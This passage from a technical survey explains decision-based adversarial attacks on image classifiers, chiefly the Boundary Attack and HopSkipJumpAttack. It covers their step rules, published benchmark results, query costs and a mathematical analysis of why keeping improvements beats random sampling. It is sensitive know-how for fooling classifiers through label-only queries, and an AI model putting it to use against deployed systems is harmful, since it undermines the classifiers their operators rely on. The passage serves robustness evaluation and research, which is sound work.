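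For a photograph, $\epsilon$ has to be small long before that. If the boundary is flat, the alignment is 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$, a sideways step one standard deviation better than average allows an inward step of only about 0.0002 of the distance.

Foolbox, the library that contains the authors' implementation, starts both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, multiplies or divides them by 1.5, and stops when $\epsilon$ falls below $10^{-7}$. ARES enlarges the steps when more than 50% of recent attempts succeed and shrinks them when fewer than 20% do.

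Rejected proposals count towards the success rates, but they affect only the length of later steps. A failure also suggests that the boundary normal points the other way, but the Boundary Attack does not use this information about direction. HopSkipJumpAttack does, so only the Boundary Attack is a fairly pure case of random variation with retained progress.

Brunner and colleagues found that this tuning did more harm than good with fewer than 15,000 queries, because the success statistics were too noisy. They instead started with longer sideways steps ($\delta = 0.05$) and shorter inward ones ($\epsilon = 0.002$), shrank both as failures accumulated, and restored them after any success or after 50 failures in a row. This helped early in the attack, but after about 10,000 queries the restored steps were too long and wasted queries.

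### How small the perturbations are

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's loss. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps towards the nearest boundary of that approximation. The Carlini and Wagner attack runs a long gradient-based optimisation.

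The tests used a nine-layer network for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), another for CIFAR-10, and three standard ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet. The score is the median, over all images, of the perturbation's squared L2 size divided by the number of coordinates, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
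|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2e-2 | 2.5e-5 | 1.0e-6 | 1.0e-6 | 9.7e-7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3e-3 | 5.8e-6 | 1.9e-7 | 7.5e-8 | 5.2e-8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.2e-3 | 7.5e-6 | 5.7e-7 | 2.2e-7 | 7.6e-8 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6e-3 | 5.6e-6 | 2.9e-7 | 1.0e-7 | 6.5e-8 |

Squaring exaggerates the differences. Measured by length, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was 2% shorter than that of the best white-box attack on CIFAR-10, and between 12% and 28% longer on the other four networks. It achieved this using only labels, while the white-box attacks had full access to the networks. On ImageNet it beat the Carlini and Wagner attack on all three networks, but Brendel and colleagues left that attack at its default settings, and DeepFool, which needs much less computation, beat it there too.

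The magnitudes fit pixel values that run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the ResNet-50 score corresponds to an L2 size of about 0.12, which is a typical change of 0.08 per pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If 0.12 is close to the nearest adversarial distance, independent noise would have to change a typical value by about 31 on the 0 to 255 scale to have a 16% chance of crossing a flat boundary. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so rounding would erase most of a 0.08 change, and an attacker who can only submit such files would need a larger one.

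In the targeted attack, the target label was the next label in the list for each MNIST or CIFAR-10 image and a randomly chosen label for each ImageNet image.

| Targeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 4.8e-3 | 3.0e-5 | 5.7e-6 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5e-3 | 3.3e-5 | 9.9e-6 |

In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were 16%, 5% and 32% longer than those of the gradient-based attack. Requiring a particular label lengthened the perturbations far more than hiding the gradients did. On VGG-19, the median targeted perturbation was nearly six times as long as the untargeted one.

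These figures are all for networks that were standard in 2017 and had not been trained to resist attack. They do not show how small a perturbation the attack would find on a current model.

### Whether the attack finds the nearest point

The attacker never accepts a longer perturbation, so the attack can get stuck at a point that is closer to the original than other adversarial inputs nearby but not the closest overall. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that such random walks are not guaranteed to converge.

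Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image and found that the runs ended in essentially two different perturbations of similar size. A single flat boundary has only one nearest point, so this image must have had a bent boundary or several boundaries nearby. The random draws determined which of the two minima a run reached, but this made little difference to the size of the perturbation. One image can't show how often such minima differ more in size. The comparison with white-box attacks is better evidence of that, though gradient-based searches can also get stuck.

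### What the attack costs

To measure computation, Brendel and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through ResNet-50 and averaged the counts over 20 images. A forward pass computes the network's output, as a query does, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
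| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's service once allowed, 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours for one image. To get from random pixels to the final perturbation, the attack must shorten the distance roughly a thousandfold. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.01, that would take fewer than 700 successful inward steps, so nearly all the queries went into failed proposals, tests of the sideways step and inward steps far smaller than 1%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, likewise attributes the attack's high query count to its brute-force sampling and rejection of proposals.

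Many of the one or two million queries in a full run go into improvements too small to see. Brendel and colleagues plotted perturbation size against the number of queries for 12 images and found that the perturbation became almost imperceptible very early in the run. In a targeted example, they started from an image of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly recognise the cat and saw no trace of the dog, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

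Brunner and colleagues' larger test suggests that this example was fairly lucky, or that a recognisable cat is a lenient standard. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v3. To save queries, they started each attack from the target-class image most similar to the original, which they moved to the boundary by binary search. They counted a run as successful once the L2 size of the change fell below 25.89, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 13 out of 255. The Boundary Attack reached this in 3% of cases after 1,000 queries, 17% after 5,000 and 33% after 15,000. They said this was already better than earlier work had reported for the attack.

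### What researchers use it for now

Researchers who want small perturbations from few queries now use other attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls the Boundary Attack pioneering but extremely inefficient, because it searches blindly, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) also cites its low query efficiency. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested election systems with three later decision-based attacks but not the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack is still the usual historical reference. *GuidedRay* (2026) credits it with introducing the decision-based setting, which is fair for deep networks but overlooks earlier work on watermarks and spam filters.

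People also still use the Boundary Attack to check robustness claims. Some defences make a network's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary further away, which is called gradient masking. An attack that never computes gradients can expose this, as Brendel and colleagues showed on networks with one such defence. *INSIGHT* (2025), which describes a system for analysing artefacts in generated images, reports a Boundary Attack test for this purpose. But the paper's formula is a straight step towards an initial adversarial example, with no random proposal and no rejection. If the test followed that formula, its result is little evidence of how the system would fare against the original attack.

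*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes a simplified Boundary Attack as one component of a security score, and counts the steps it takes to reach the boundary from 50 random test points. This step count depends on the step size and does not measure the smallest perturbation.

Someone with full access to the model can follow the boundary faster. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues also started from an adversarial point and followed the boundary towards the original, but they computed the boundary's direction from gradients instead of drawing random steps.

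The default runs in current software are also much shorter than the 2017 runs. Foolbox stops after 25,000 steps and ARES after 20, whereas the scores for ResNet-50 came from runs of about 1.2 million forward passes. A tester who keeps these defaults will usually miss smaller perturbations that a longer run could find, and may conclude that a model is more robust than it is.

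## Why keeping improvements beats independent sampling

The Boundary Attack beats independent sampling because each attempt makes a small random change to the best point so far. An attacker who draws random directions independently can also keep the best one, but doesn't use it to choose the next.

We can estimate how much keeping improvements helps when the boundary is flat. The estimate below is our own simplified calculation, not a published result. It assumes that the attacker always uses the best step size, and at first it ignores the queries spent on shrinking the perturbation.

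### The gain from one random tilt

Let the current perturbation point in the unit direction $u$, with alignment $c$. Along this direction the boundary lies at distance $r/c$ from the original, and we suppose that the attacker has already found that crossing. The attacker tilts $u$ slightly at random to get a new direction $u'$, then queries the point at the same distance $r/c$ along $u'$. That point is adversarial when

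$$\frac{r}{c}\,(u' \cdot n) \ge r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad u' \cdot n \ge c.$$

A yes therefore means that the tilt improved the alignment or left it unchanged. The attacker still doesn't know $c$, but one query is enough to compare the new direction with the old one. After a yes, the attacker keeps $u'$ and shrinks the perturbation to the new crossing, which is closer to the original, and after a no, goes back to $u$.

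Suppose the attacker tilts $u$ by adding a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate and rescaling the result to unit length. As with the sideways step of the Boundary Attack, the alignment shifts by a random amount and loses a little in the rescaling. With a standard normal variable $z$ and the step measured by $s = c\sigma d/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, the total change is

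$$\Delta c \approx \frac{1-c^2}{c\,d}\left(s z - \frac{s^2}{2}\right).$$

The attacker keeps the tilt if $z$ exceeds $s/2$, which happens with probability $1 - \Phi(s/2)$. Failed tilts change nothing. The average gain per query is therefore $(1-c^2)/(cd)$ multiplied by

$$\psi(s) = s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\right) - \frac{s^2}{2}\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

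The same function describes the (1+1) evolution strategy, one of the oldest random search methods. It keeps one candidate, makes a randomly changed copy of it, and switches to the copy if it is at least as good. *The Quantum Sphere* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for optimisation methods, gives the constants for the simplest test problem, in which the search must approach a point using only comparisons of which of two candidates is closer to it. The function $\psi$ reaches its maximum of 0.2025 at $s = 1.224$, where 27% of the copies succeed.

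With that step size, $c^2$ grows on average by $0.405\,(1-c^2)/d$ per query. Starting from a random direction, where $c$ is close to zero, the attacker has after $t$ queries

$$c^2 = 1 - e^{-0.405\,t/d}.$$

The approximations need a large $d$ and small tilts, so the formula is unreliable for the first hundred queries or so.

For the cat photograph at an alignment of 0.1, the perturbation is $10\,r$ long. The best tilt turns the direction by about 1.8 degrees and succeeds 27% of the time. Each success shortens the perturbation by about 0.05%, but successes are common enough for these reductions to add up.

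| Perturbation reached | Chance per independent draw | Queries with random tilts | Best of as many independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10r$ | $10^{-330}$ | 3,700 | $108r$ |
| $5r$ | $10^{-1337}$ | 15,000 | $98r$ |
| $2r$ | $10^{-9406}$ | 107,000 | $88r$ |
| $1.1r$ | $10^{-57246}$ | 651,000 | $81r$ |

After 20,000 queries, the formula gives $t/d = 0.133$ and $c = 0.23$, so random tilts have reduced the perturbation to about $4.4\,r$. The best of 20,000 independent directions typically gives a perturbation of about $97\,r$. The comparison counts about one query per direction for both methods. Independent sampling can achieve this by testing each new direction at the best distance so far and searching for the crossing only after a yes, which happens about ten times in 20,000 draws.

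While $t$ is much smaller than $d$, the distance is roughly $r\sqrt{d/(0.405\,t)}$, so quadrupling the number of queries halves the perturbation. Progress slows near the nearest point. For the cat photograph, halving the remaining misalignment, $1-c^2$, takes about 258,000 queries however small it already is. The number of queries needed to reach a given multiple of $r$ grows in proportion to $d$. For a 32 × 32 colour image, random tilts reach $2r$ in about 2,200 queries, whereas independent sampling would need about $10^{194}$ draws.

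### Choosing the tilt and paying for the shrinking

The best tilt depends on $c$, which the attacker cannot measure. Using a very small tilt doesn't solve this problem. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (2018) explains that, for the evolution strategy, tiny steps succeed most often, but significant progress needs larger ones.

The attacker can instead use the success rate to set the step size. The one-fifth success rule enlarges the step after each success and shrinks it by a smaller factor after each failure, so that about 20% of proposals succeed. According to the constants in *The Quantum Sphere*, this achieves 93% of the best possible progress, and the attacker doesn't need to know $c$. Aiming for a higher success rate can make progress much slower. The formula for $\psi$ gives 71% of the best progress if 40% of the tilts succeed, and only 42% if 45% succeed.

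This suggests that the Boundary Attack's rule of shortening sideways steps when far fewer than half succeed can easily make them too short. The figures do not transfer exactly to the Boundary Attack, because its current point often lies slightly inside the adversarial region, where a sideways step of a given length succeeds more often.

The calculation has so far assumed that shrinking takes no queries. An attacker can avoid separate queries for it by moving inward a small, well-chosen fraction of the distance before each query, as the Boundary Attack does. On a flat boundary, the best combination of tilt and inward step succeeds at least 11.7% of the time, and the exponent becomes at least $0.166\,t/d$ instead of $0.405\,t/d$. Accounting for shrinking therefore multiplies the number of queries by at most 2.4. After 20,000 queries the perturbation would be $6.8\,r$ long instead of $4.4\,r$,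 still far below $97\,r$.

Brendel and colleagues' tests of the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 provide a rough check of the model. The attack used 1.2 million queries, or about eight per coordinate. For that many queries, the model predicts a final perturbation of $1.02\,r$ if shrinking takes no queries, and no more than $1.17\,r$ if it does. The attack's median perturbation was 15% longer than that of the best white-box attack. This agreement is encouraging but probably partly luck, because the network's boundary is not flat, the white-box perturbation is only an upper limit on $r$, and the attack stopped when its inward steps became negligible instead of at a chosen distance.

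The other half of the comparison, the $97\,r$, is harder to check because Brendel and colleagues give no figures for line searches in random directions. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, independent noise did better than a flat boundary would allow, so the model may exaggerate the gap for some images. Noise still failed on nearly all the ImageNet photographs, though.

### How much a yes-or-no answer can be worth

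The chance that a single random direction has an alignment of at least $c$ is, to leading order, $(1-c^2)^{d/2}$. Inserting the alignment reached after $t$ queries gives about

$$e^{-0.2\,t}.$$

With each query that uses random tilts, the number of independent draws needed to match the result therefore grows by a factor of about 1.22. After 20,000 queries, that number is about $10^{1759}$.

No method can make this factor larger than 2. After $t$ yes-or-no answers there are only $2^t$ possible sequences of answers, so a given method can end in at most $2^t$ different directions. (A method that uses random numbers can draw them all in advance, which leaves the count unchanged.) Suppose the boundary normal is equally likely to point anywhere. The chance that at least one of the $2^t$ final directions has alignment $c$ is then at most $2^t(1-c^2)^{d/2}$. For a good chance of success, $(1-c^2)^{d/2}$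 cannot be much smaller than $2^{-t} = e^{-0.69\,t}$, which means that

$$c^2 \lesssim 1 - e^{-1.39\,t/d}.$$

For the cat photograph, an attacker with 20,000 queries cannot reliably bring the perturbation below about $2.4\,r$, and getting to $2r$ takes at least 31,000. This limit also applies to methods that learn from failures. An attacker can beat it only by already knowing something about the normal or by getting more than one bit from each query.

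Random tilts use rather little of the information in the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. With a 27% chance of a yes, it carries 0.84 bits. The tilts turn each answer into 0.29 bits of progress towards the normal, and much of the rest is lost because the attacker does not use what failed directions reveal.

*Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) applies a similar count to search methods that rank several candidates. Ranking $m$ candidates yields at most $\log_2(m!)$ bits, or about 22 bits for ten candidates. A decision-based attacker could rank ten directions by the distance to the boundary along each, but would need to make queries to produce the ranking.

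Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied the more general problem of minimising a function when one can learn only which of two points has the lower value. One of their examples is an optician who keeps asking a patient whether a lens is better or worse. In the flat-boundary model, a query at the current distance is a comparison of this kind. They proved that when the answers have a fixed chance of being wrong, the expected error after $T$ comparisons in $n$ dimensions cannot, in the worst case, fall faster than

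$$c_1\,e^{-c_2 T/n}.$$

The number of comparisons must therefore grow at least in proportion to the dimension. The theorem's constant $c_2$ grows without limit as the answers approach perfect reliability, so the theorem gives no bound for a classifier that always answers correctly. The counting argument above covers that case.

The algorithm of Jamieson and colleagues picks a coordinate at random and searches along it for the lowest point. When the answers contain no errors, every few comparisons halve the interval that can contain that point. Both outcomes of a comparison narrow the search, unlike in a method that keeps improvements and discards everything else. They note that random directions would work as well as single coordinates. Either way, the number of comparisons is proportional to the dimension, apart from logarithmic factors.

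### What the theory proves about keeping improvements

The flat-boundary estimate assumes the best step size and follows average progress, so it does not prove that the search converges. Convergence proofs do exist for the (1+1) evolution strategy. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy* (2017) reviews earlier work by Jägersküpper, who analysed the strategy on the problem of approaching a single point and found that its convergence rate is proportional to $1/d$.

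Morinaga, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-ES on Locally Strongly Convex and Lipschitz Smooth Functions*, extended this to functions that resemble a bowl with one lowest point. The bowl may be steeper in some directions than in others, as long as its curvature stays between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$. They showed that if $d$ is large enough, the long-run average factor by which the distance to the lowest point changes per step lies between

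$$e^{-1/d} \quad \text{and} \quad e^{-k L/(dU)}$$

for some constant $k$. The strategy needs no knowledge of $L$ or $U$, because it adjusts its steps by the success rate alone. The search always converges, and the number of steps is proportional to $d$ with at worst an extra factor of about $U/L$ for a long, narrow bowl. Morinaga and colleagues also ran the strategy in up to 10,000 dimensions with $U/L$ as large as a million, and the measured rates fitted these bounds.

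We can use this to estimate what a bent boundary would cost the attacker. Near the nearest adversarial point, let $y_i$ be the sideways displacement along the $i$th direction in which the boundary bends, and let $\kappa_i$ be its curvature there, positive if it bends away from the original. The squared distance from the original to the boundary is then approximately

$$r^2 + \sum_i (1 + \kappa_i r)\,y_i^2 .$$

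On a flat boundary, all the factors are 1 and the bowl is perfectly round. If every bend has a radius of at least $2r$, the factors lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so $U/L$ is at most 3. A moderately bent boundary should therefore slow the attack by only a small factor, leaving it much faster than independent sampling. This estimate holds only close to the nearest point. The theorem requires the whole area the search moves through to be bowl-shaped, and nobody has shown this for the boundary of a deep network.

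Older theory explains why the number of steps grows in proportion to $d$ instead of exponentially. Patel, Smith and Zabinsky (1989), in *Pure adaptive search in Monte Carlo optimization*, analysed an idealised method that draws each new point uniformly from all points at least as good as the current one. For convex problems, the expected number of iterations grows at most linearly with the dimension, while independent sampling needs exponentially many. Zabinsky and Smith (1992), in *Pure adaptive search in global optimization*, extended the result to objectives that may have many local minima but cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

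On the flat boundary, directions can be ranked by alignment. A direction drawn uniformly from those at least as good as the current one is equally likely to land anywhere in that part of the ranking, so the share of directions that are still better shrinks on average by a factor of $e$ in each iteration (averaging the logarithm of the factor). Reaching a perturbation of $10\,r$, where the share is $10^{-330}$, takes about 760 iterations. This is the natural logarithm of the number of draws that independent sampling would need, and it is proportional to $d$.

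An attacker can't run pure adaptive search directly on a photograph, because it requires drawing uniformly from the better directions. Finding even one of these by drawing at random would take as many queries as independent sampling. Random tilts avoid this problem by searching close to the current direction, where better directions are common. They need about 3,700 queries to reach $10\,r$, or five for each iteration of pure adaptive search. On a flat boundary, an attacker limited to local search can therefore still get most of the advantage of keeping improvements.

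### Turning a rare event into a series of likely ones

Statisticians use the same idea, called multi-level splitting, to estimate very small probabilities. They divide a rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has occurred. In the flat-boundary model, one random direction in ten reaches the boundary within about $303\,r$, one in a hundred within $167\,r$ and one in a thousand within $126\,r$. Continuing this way divides an event of probability $10^{-330}$ into 330 stages of probability 1/10. An independent sampler has to pass all 330 in a single draw, so the probabilities multiply. An attacker who keeps each improvement can pass the stages one at a time, and the total number of queries is the sum of the queries for each stage, about 11 with random tilts.

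Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used splitting to estimate how often random changes to an input make a network fail. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw several thousand random inputs and compute for each how close the network came to failing. For a classifier, this is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the correct one.
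2. Keep the best tenth and copy these inputs at random until there are as many as before.
3. Move each copy many times by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level of the worst input kept.
4. Repeat from the second step until enough of the inputs cause a failure, and multiply the surviving fractions to get the probability.

They tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had already used formal methods to show that the network can violate 172 of the 500 properties in the test. Ten billion independent samples failed to find a violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for independent sampling. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328.

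This directly measures the advantage of keeping improvements, although in only six dimensions. On image classifiers with up to about two million weights, the estimates from splitting agreed with those from independent sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to measure. For rarer failures, there was nothing to compare the splitting estimates with. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, as zero.

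Their method needs the network's scores. With decisions alone, every input that does not cause a failure looks the same, so the method cannot pick the best tenth to keep. The Boundary Attack instead defines its stages by the distance to the original input. It also takes less computation, because an attacker needs only one failure and can follow a single point, while estimating a probability accurately requires a large set of points that represent the whole failure region.

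Webb and colleagues point out that, against a real adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. They also note that their method can miss failures that occupy a small enough part of the space.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, calculate that estimating a probability $p$ to a given relative accuracy by independent sampling takes a number of draws proportional to $1/p$. They avoid this by centring the random noise on the most probable point of the failure region and correcting for the shift afterwards. If the noise has the same size in every coordinate, that point is the failure nearest to the original input. On a flat boundary, half of all draws around it would be adversarial. Finding that point is a decision-based attacker's whole task, but Bai and colleagues find it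 with an optimisation method that uses the network's structure and weights, which such an attacker cannot see.

### Why the same method cannot guess a password

To gain this advantage, an attacker first needs a starting point in the adversarial region. Without a photograph of a bus, the attacker would have to find one by independent sampling, trying random pixels until the classifier returned "bus". The attacker also needs to be able to tell whether one success is better than another, here by comparing their distances to the original. Finally, inputs close together must tend to get related answers. On the flat boundary, a small tilt of a successful direction has a 27% chance of being an improvement because most directions near a good one are almost as good.

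A password lacks the last two. Suppose a password is eight lower-case letters chosen at random, which gives $26^8$, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Independent guesses take about 209 billion attempts on average. Never repeating a guess halves that number, which is the most that remembering earlier attempts can save. A guess with seven correct letters gets the same "no" as one with none, so the guesser can't recognize an improvement to keep, and changing one letter of the previous guess has no advantage over any other untried guess.

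Now suppose the login page showed how many letters were correct. The guesser could change one random letter at a time and keep the change whenever the count went up. This would take about 540 guesses on average if all eight letters were wrong at the start. The password and the number of possibilities are unchanged, and the method is no more sophisticated than the Boundary Attack.

The ordinary password is so hard to guess because each guess tests only one password. Nearly every answer is "no", and each "no" rules out one possibility. One-bit answers would not be a serious obstacle if each could rule out half the remaining possibilities. Then 38 answers would be enough, since 209 billion is less than $2^{38}$. An attacker at the decision boundary can choose queries for which both answers are reasonably likely.

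A classifier can contain a target that is as hard to find as a password. Suppose the large "bus" region is far from the cat photograph, but a tiny, isolated pocket of inputs also labelled "bus" lies very close to it. A search that begins at a bus photograph will follow the boundary of the large region and almost certainly never touch the pocket. The attack then returns a perturbation much longer than $r$, and the attacker cannot tell from the answers that a shorter one exists. The length of the perturbation found by a decision-based attack is therefore only an upper limit on $r$.

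The attacker's task can be easy even when the answers at different points are unrelated. If a classifier assigned labels at random to very small cells of the input space, with one cell in a thousand labelled "bus", an attacker adding random noise of almost any length would find a "bus" cell within about a thousand draws. Keeping improvements would still not help, because a success at one point would not make success nearby any more likely.

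### Getting stuck at a local minimum

Even when neighbouring inputs get related answers, keeping only improvements can lead to an adversarial input that isn't the closest one. Suppose the "tiger cat" region has two flat sides at right angles, one at distance $r$ from the photograph and the other at $3r$. If the attack starts closer to the normal of the further side, each successful tilt brings it closer to that normal, and it settles at $3r$. To improve on this, a proposal would have to cross the nearer side at a distance of less than $3r$, which takes an alignment of at least 1/3 with that side's normal. For an input as long as the cat photograph, a random tilt of any size achieves this with a probability of at most about $10^{-3852}$, so the attacker's odds are again those of independent sampling.

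Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima by coupling with quadratic models*, proved a general result of this kind for a related method that draws several candidates at a time and moves towards a weighted average of the best ones. Unlike the (1+1) strategy, this method can move to a worse point. If it starts close enough to a local minimum with small enough steps, and the function is smooth and bowl-shaped there, it converges to that minimum with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, even if a much better minimum exists elsewhere. The probability never quite reaches 1, because a random step can always be long enough to leave the area.

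Gissler illustrates this with a standard ten-dimensional test function that has many local minima. Runs that started near one of the worse minima converged to it at the same rate as they would on a simple bowl of the same shape, so steady progress doesn't show that a search is heading for the best solution.

The simplest remedy is to start again from a different point. In the example with two sides, about six in ten of the random directions that leave the "tiger cat" region cross the nearer side first, so a few restarts would probably find it. Restarts help much less if the nearest adversarial point is in a small pocket, because very few starting points lead there.

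## HopSkipJumpAttack: estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack discards the direction of every failed proposal, although each failure suggests that the boundary normal points the opposite way. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason the attack is inefficient. HopSkipJumpAttack instead makes many tiny test moves from one boundary point, combines all the answers into an estimate of the boundary normal, and takes one large step along it.

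### One iteration

Let $\tilde{x}$ be the current adversarial point and $D$ its distance from the original $x^\star$. Iteration number $t$ of the L2 version goes as follows:

1. Run a binary search on the line from $\tilde{x}$ to $x^\star$ and stop just on the adversarial side of the boundary, at a point $x_t$.
2. Draw $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1 and query the probes $x_t + \delta u_b$, where $\delta$ is very small.
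3. Average the directions, reversing each one that got a no:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b .$$

4. Move from $x_t$ in the direction of this average by $\|x_t - x^\star\|_2/\sqrt{t}$. If the new point is not adversarial, halve the step until it is. The next iteration starts from there.

The first iteration uses 100 probes, and the number grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. For the cat photograph, each binary search takes 26 queries. The attack ends with one more binary search.

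We can follow one iteration in the two-dimensional example from the Boundary Attack. The original is at (0, 0), every point with a second coordinate of at least 2 is adversarial, and the attacker starts at (4, 3). The binary search ends at (2.67, 2), at a distance of 3.33 from the original. Suppose the attacker then sends four probes.

| Probe direction | Answer | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
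| (0.80, 0.60) | yes | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | yes | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| (0.96, −0.28) | no | (−0.96, 0.28) |
| (−0.28, −0.96) | no | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Sum | | (−0.48, 2.64) |

The sum points almost straight up, with an alignment of 0.98. A step of 3.33 in that direction ends at (2.07, 5.28), which is 5.67 from the original, further away than the starting point. The next binary search returns to the boundary at (0.78, 2), which is 2.15 from the original. The nearest adversarial point is at distance 2.

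HopSkipJumpAttack starts each iteration from the boundary point found in the last one, without checking whether that point is closer to the original image than the one before it. The new point can be further away if the estimate is poor and the step is long. On a flat boundary, an attacker who began with a perturbation of $10\,r$ for the cat photograph would typically have one of $11.7\,r$ after the first iteration, because the first step is as long as the perturbation. The probes within a batch are independent samples, so the attacker can send them all at once.

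For L-infinity, the attacker moves every coordinate by the same amount, using only the sign of each coordinate of the average to choose the direction. To return to the boundary, the attacker limits how far any coordinate may differ from its original value and finds the right limit by binary search.

### How good the estimate is

The component of a random direction along the boundary normal has an average absolute value of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. On a flat boundary, reversing the directions that got a no gives all these components the same sign, so over $B$ probes they add up to $B\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. The sideways parts of the probes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about $\sqrt{B}$. When $B$ is much smaller than $d$, the alignment of the average with the normal is therefore about

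$$\frac{B\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{\sqrt{B}} = \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}} .$$

For the cat photograph, 100 probes give an alignment of 0.021, ten times that of a single probe. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) also calculate about 0.02 for this case in *QEBA*. Averaging the probes works much better than picking the best of the 100 random directions, which would have an alignment of only about 0.0065. The attacker also could not tell which direction was best.

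An alignment of 0.021 still means an angle of 88.8 degrees to the normal. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive a formula that also covers large batches, which for a flat boundary and reliable answers is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi (d-1)/(2B)}} .$$

By this formula, an alignment of 0.5 would take about 79,000 probes from a single boundary point. HopSkipJumpAttack never approximates the normal well and makes progress through a long series of poor estimates, although *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* criticises attacks of this type for the large query budgets they need to approximate it.

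Choosing probes at right angles to one another helps only in very large batches. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculated the average squared alignment for such probes as

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(B-1)\right).$$

They derived it for a related attack that estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction, but the geometry is the same. With as many probes as dimensions, the alignment would be about 0.80, compared with 0.62 for independent probes. With 100 probes for a photograph, the two alignments are practically the same.

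### What the failures are worth on a flat boundary

Suppose the attacker sends only probes perpendicular to the current perturbation, always takes the best step, and pays nothing for the binary searches. Each batch then raises the squared alignment $c^2$ of the perturbation by about $(1-c^2) \cdot 2B/(\pi d)$. After $t$ queries,

$$c^2 = 1 - e^{-0.64\,t/d} .$$

The chance that one independent draw does as well is about $e^{-0.32\,t}$, compared with $e^{-0.2\,t}$ for random tilts that keep only improvements. Each query therefore multiplies the number of independent draws needed to match the result by about 1.37 instead of 1.22. The limit for any method is 2. HopSkipJumpAttack itself probes in all directions instead of only perpendicular ones, which makes little difference while $c$ is small but slows the attack near the nearest point.

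This gain is fairly modest. After 20,000 queries on the cat photograph, averaging would reach about $3.5\,r$, compared with $4.4\,r$ for random tilts and $97\,r$ for independent sampling. So on a flat boundary, random tilts provide most of the advantage over independent sampling, even though they use no information from the failures.

Research on evolution strategies has found something similar. These methods can rank many candidates and move by a weighted sum of them. According to *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019), the best weights are symmetric about zero, so bad candidates count as much as good ones. With these weights, the search is 2.475 times as fast as one that keeps only improvements. The factor is smaller for the decision-based attacker, about 1.57, because a yes or no gives the sign of a probe's component along the normal but not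 its size. On a flat boundary, signs alone yield $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the progress that exact sizes would.

The batch size cancels out of this calculation as long as it is much smaller than $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same in practice. When they multiplied the default number of probes by up to five, each iteration made more progress, but the perturbation after a given total number of queries hardly changed.

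### Choosing the length of the probes

The binary search stops slightly inside the adversarial region. If the probes are too short to cross the boundary from there, every answer is yes and the attacker learns nothing. Probe length would not matter if the search stopped exactly on a flat boundary.

Chen and colleagues match the probe length to the remaining gap. They stop the binary search once it has located the crossing to within a fraction $\theta$ of the line, so the gap is at most $\theta D$. A probe of length $\delta$ typically moves $\delta/\sqrt{d}$ along the normal, and setting this equal to $\theta D$ gives $\delta = \sqrt{d}\,\theta D$. For L2 they choose $\theta = d^{-3/2}$, which makes the probe length

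$$\delta = \frac{D}{d} .$$

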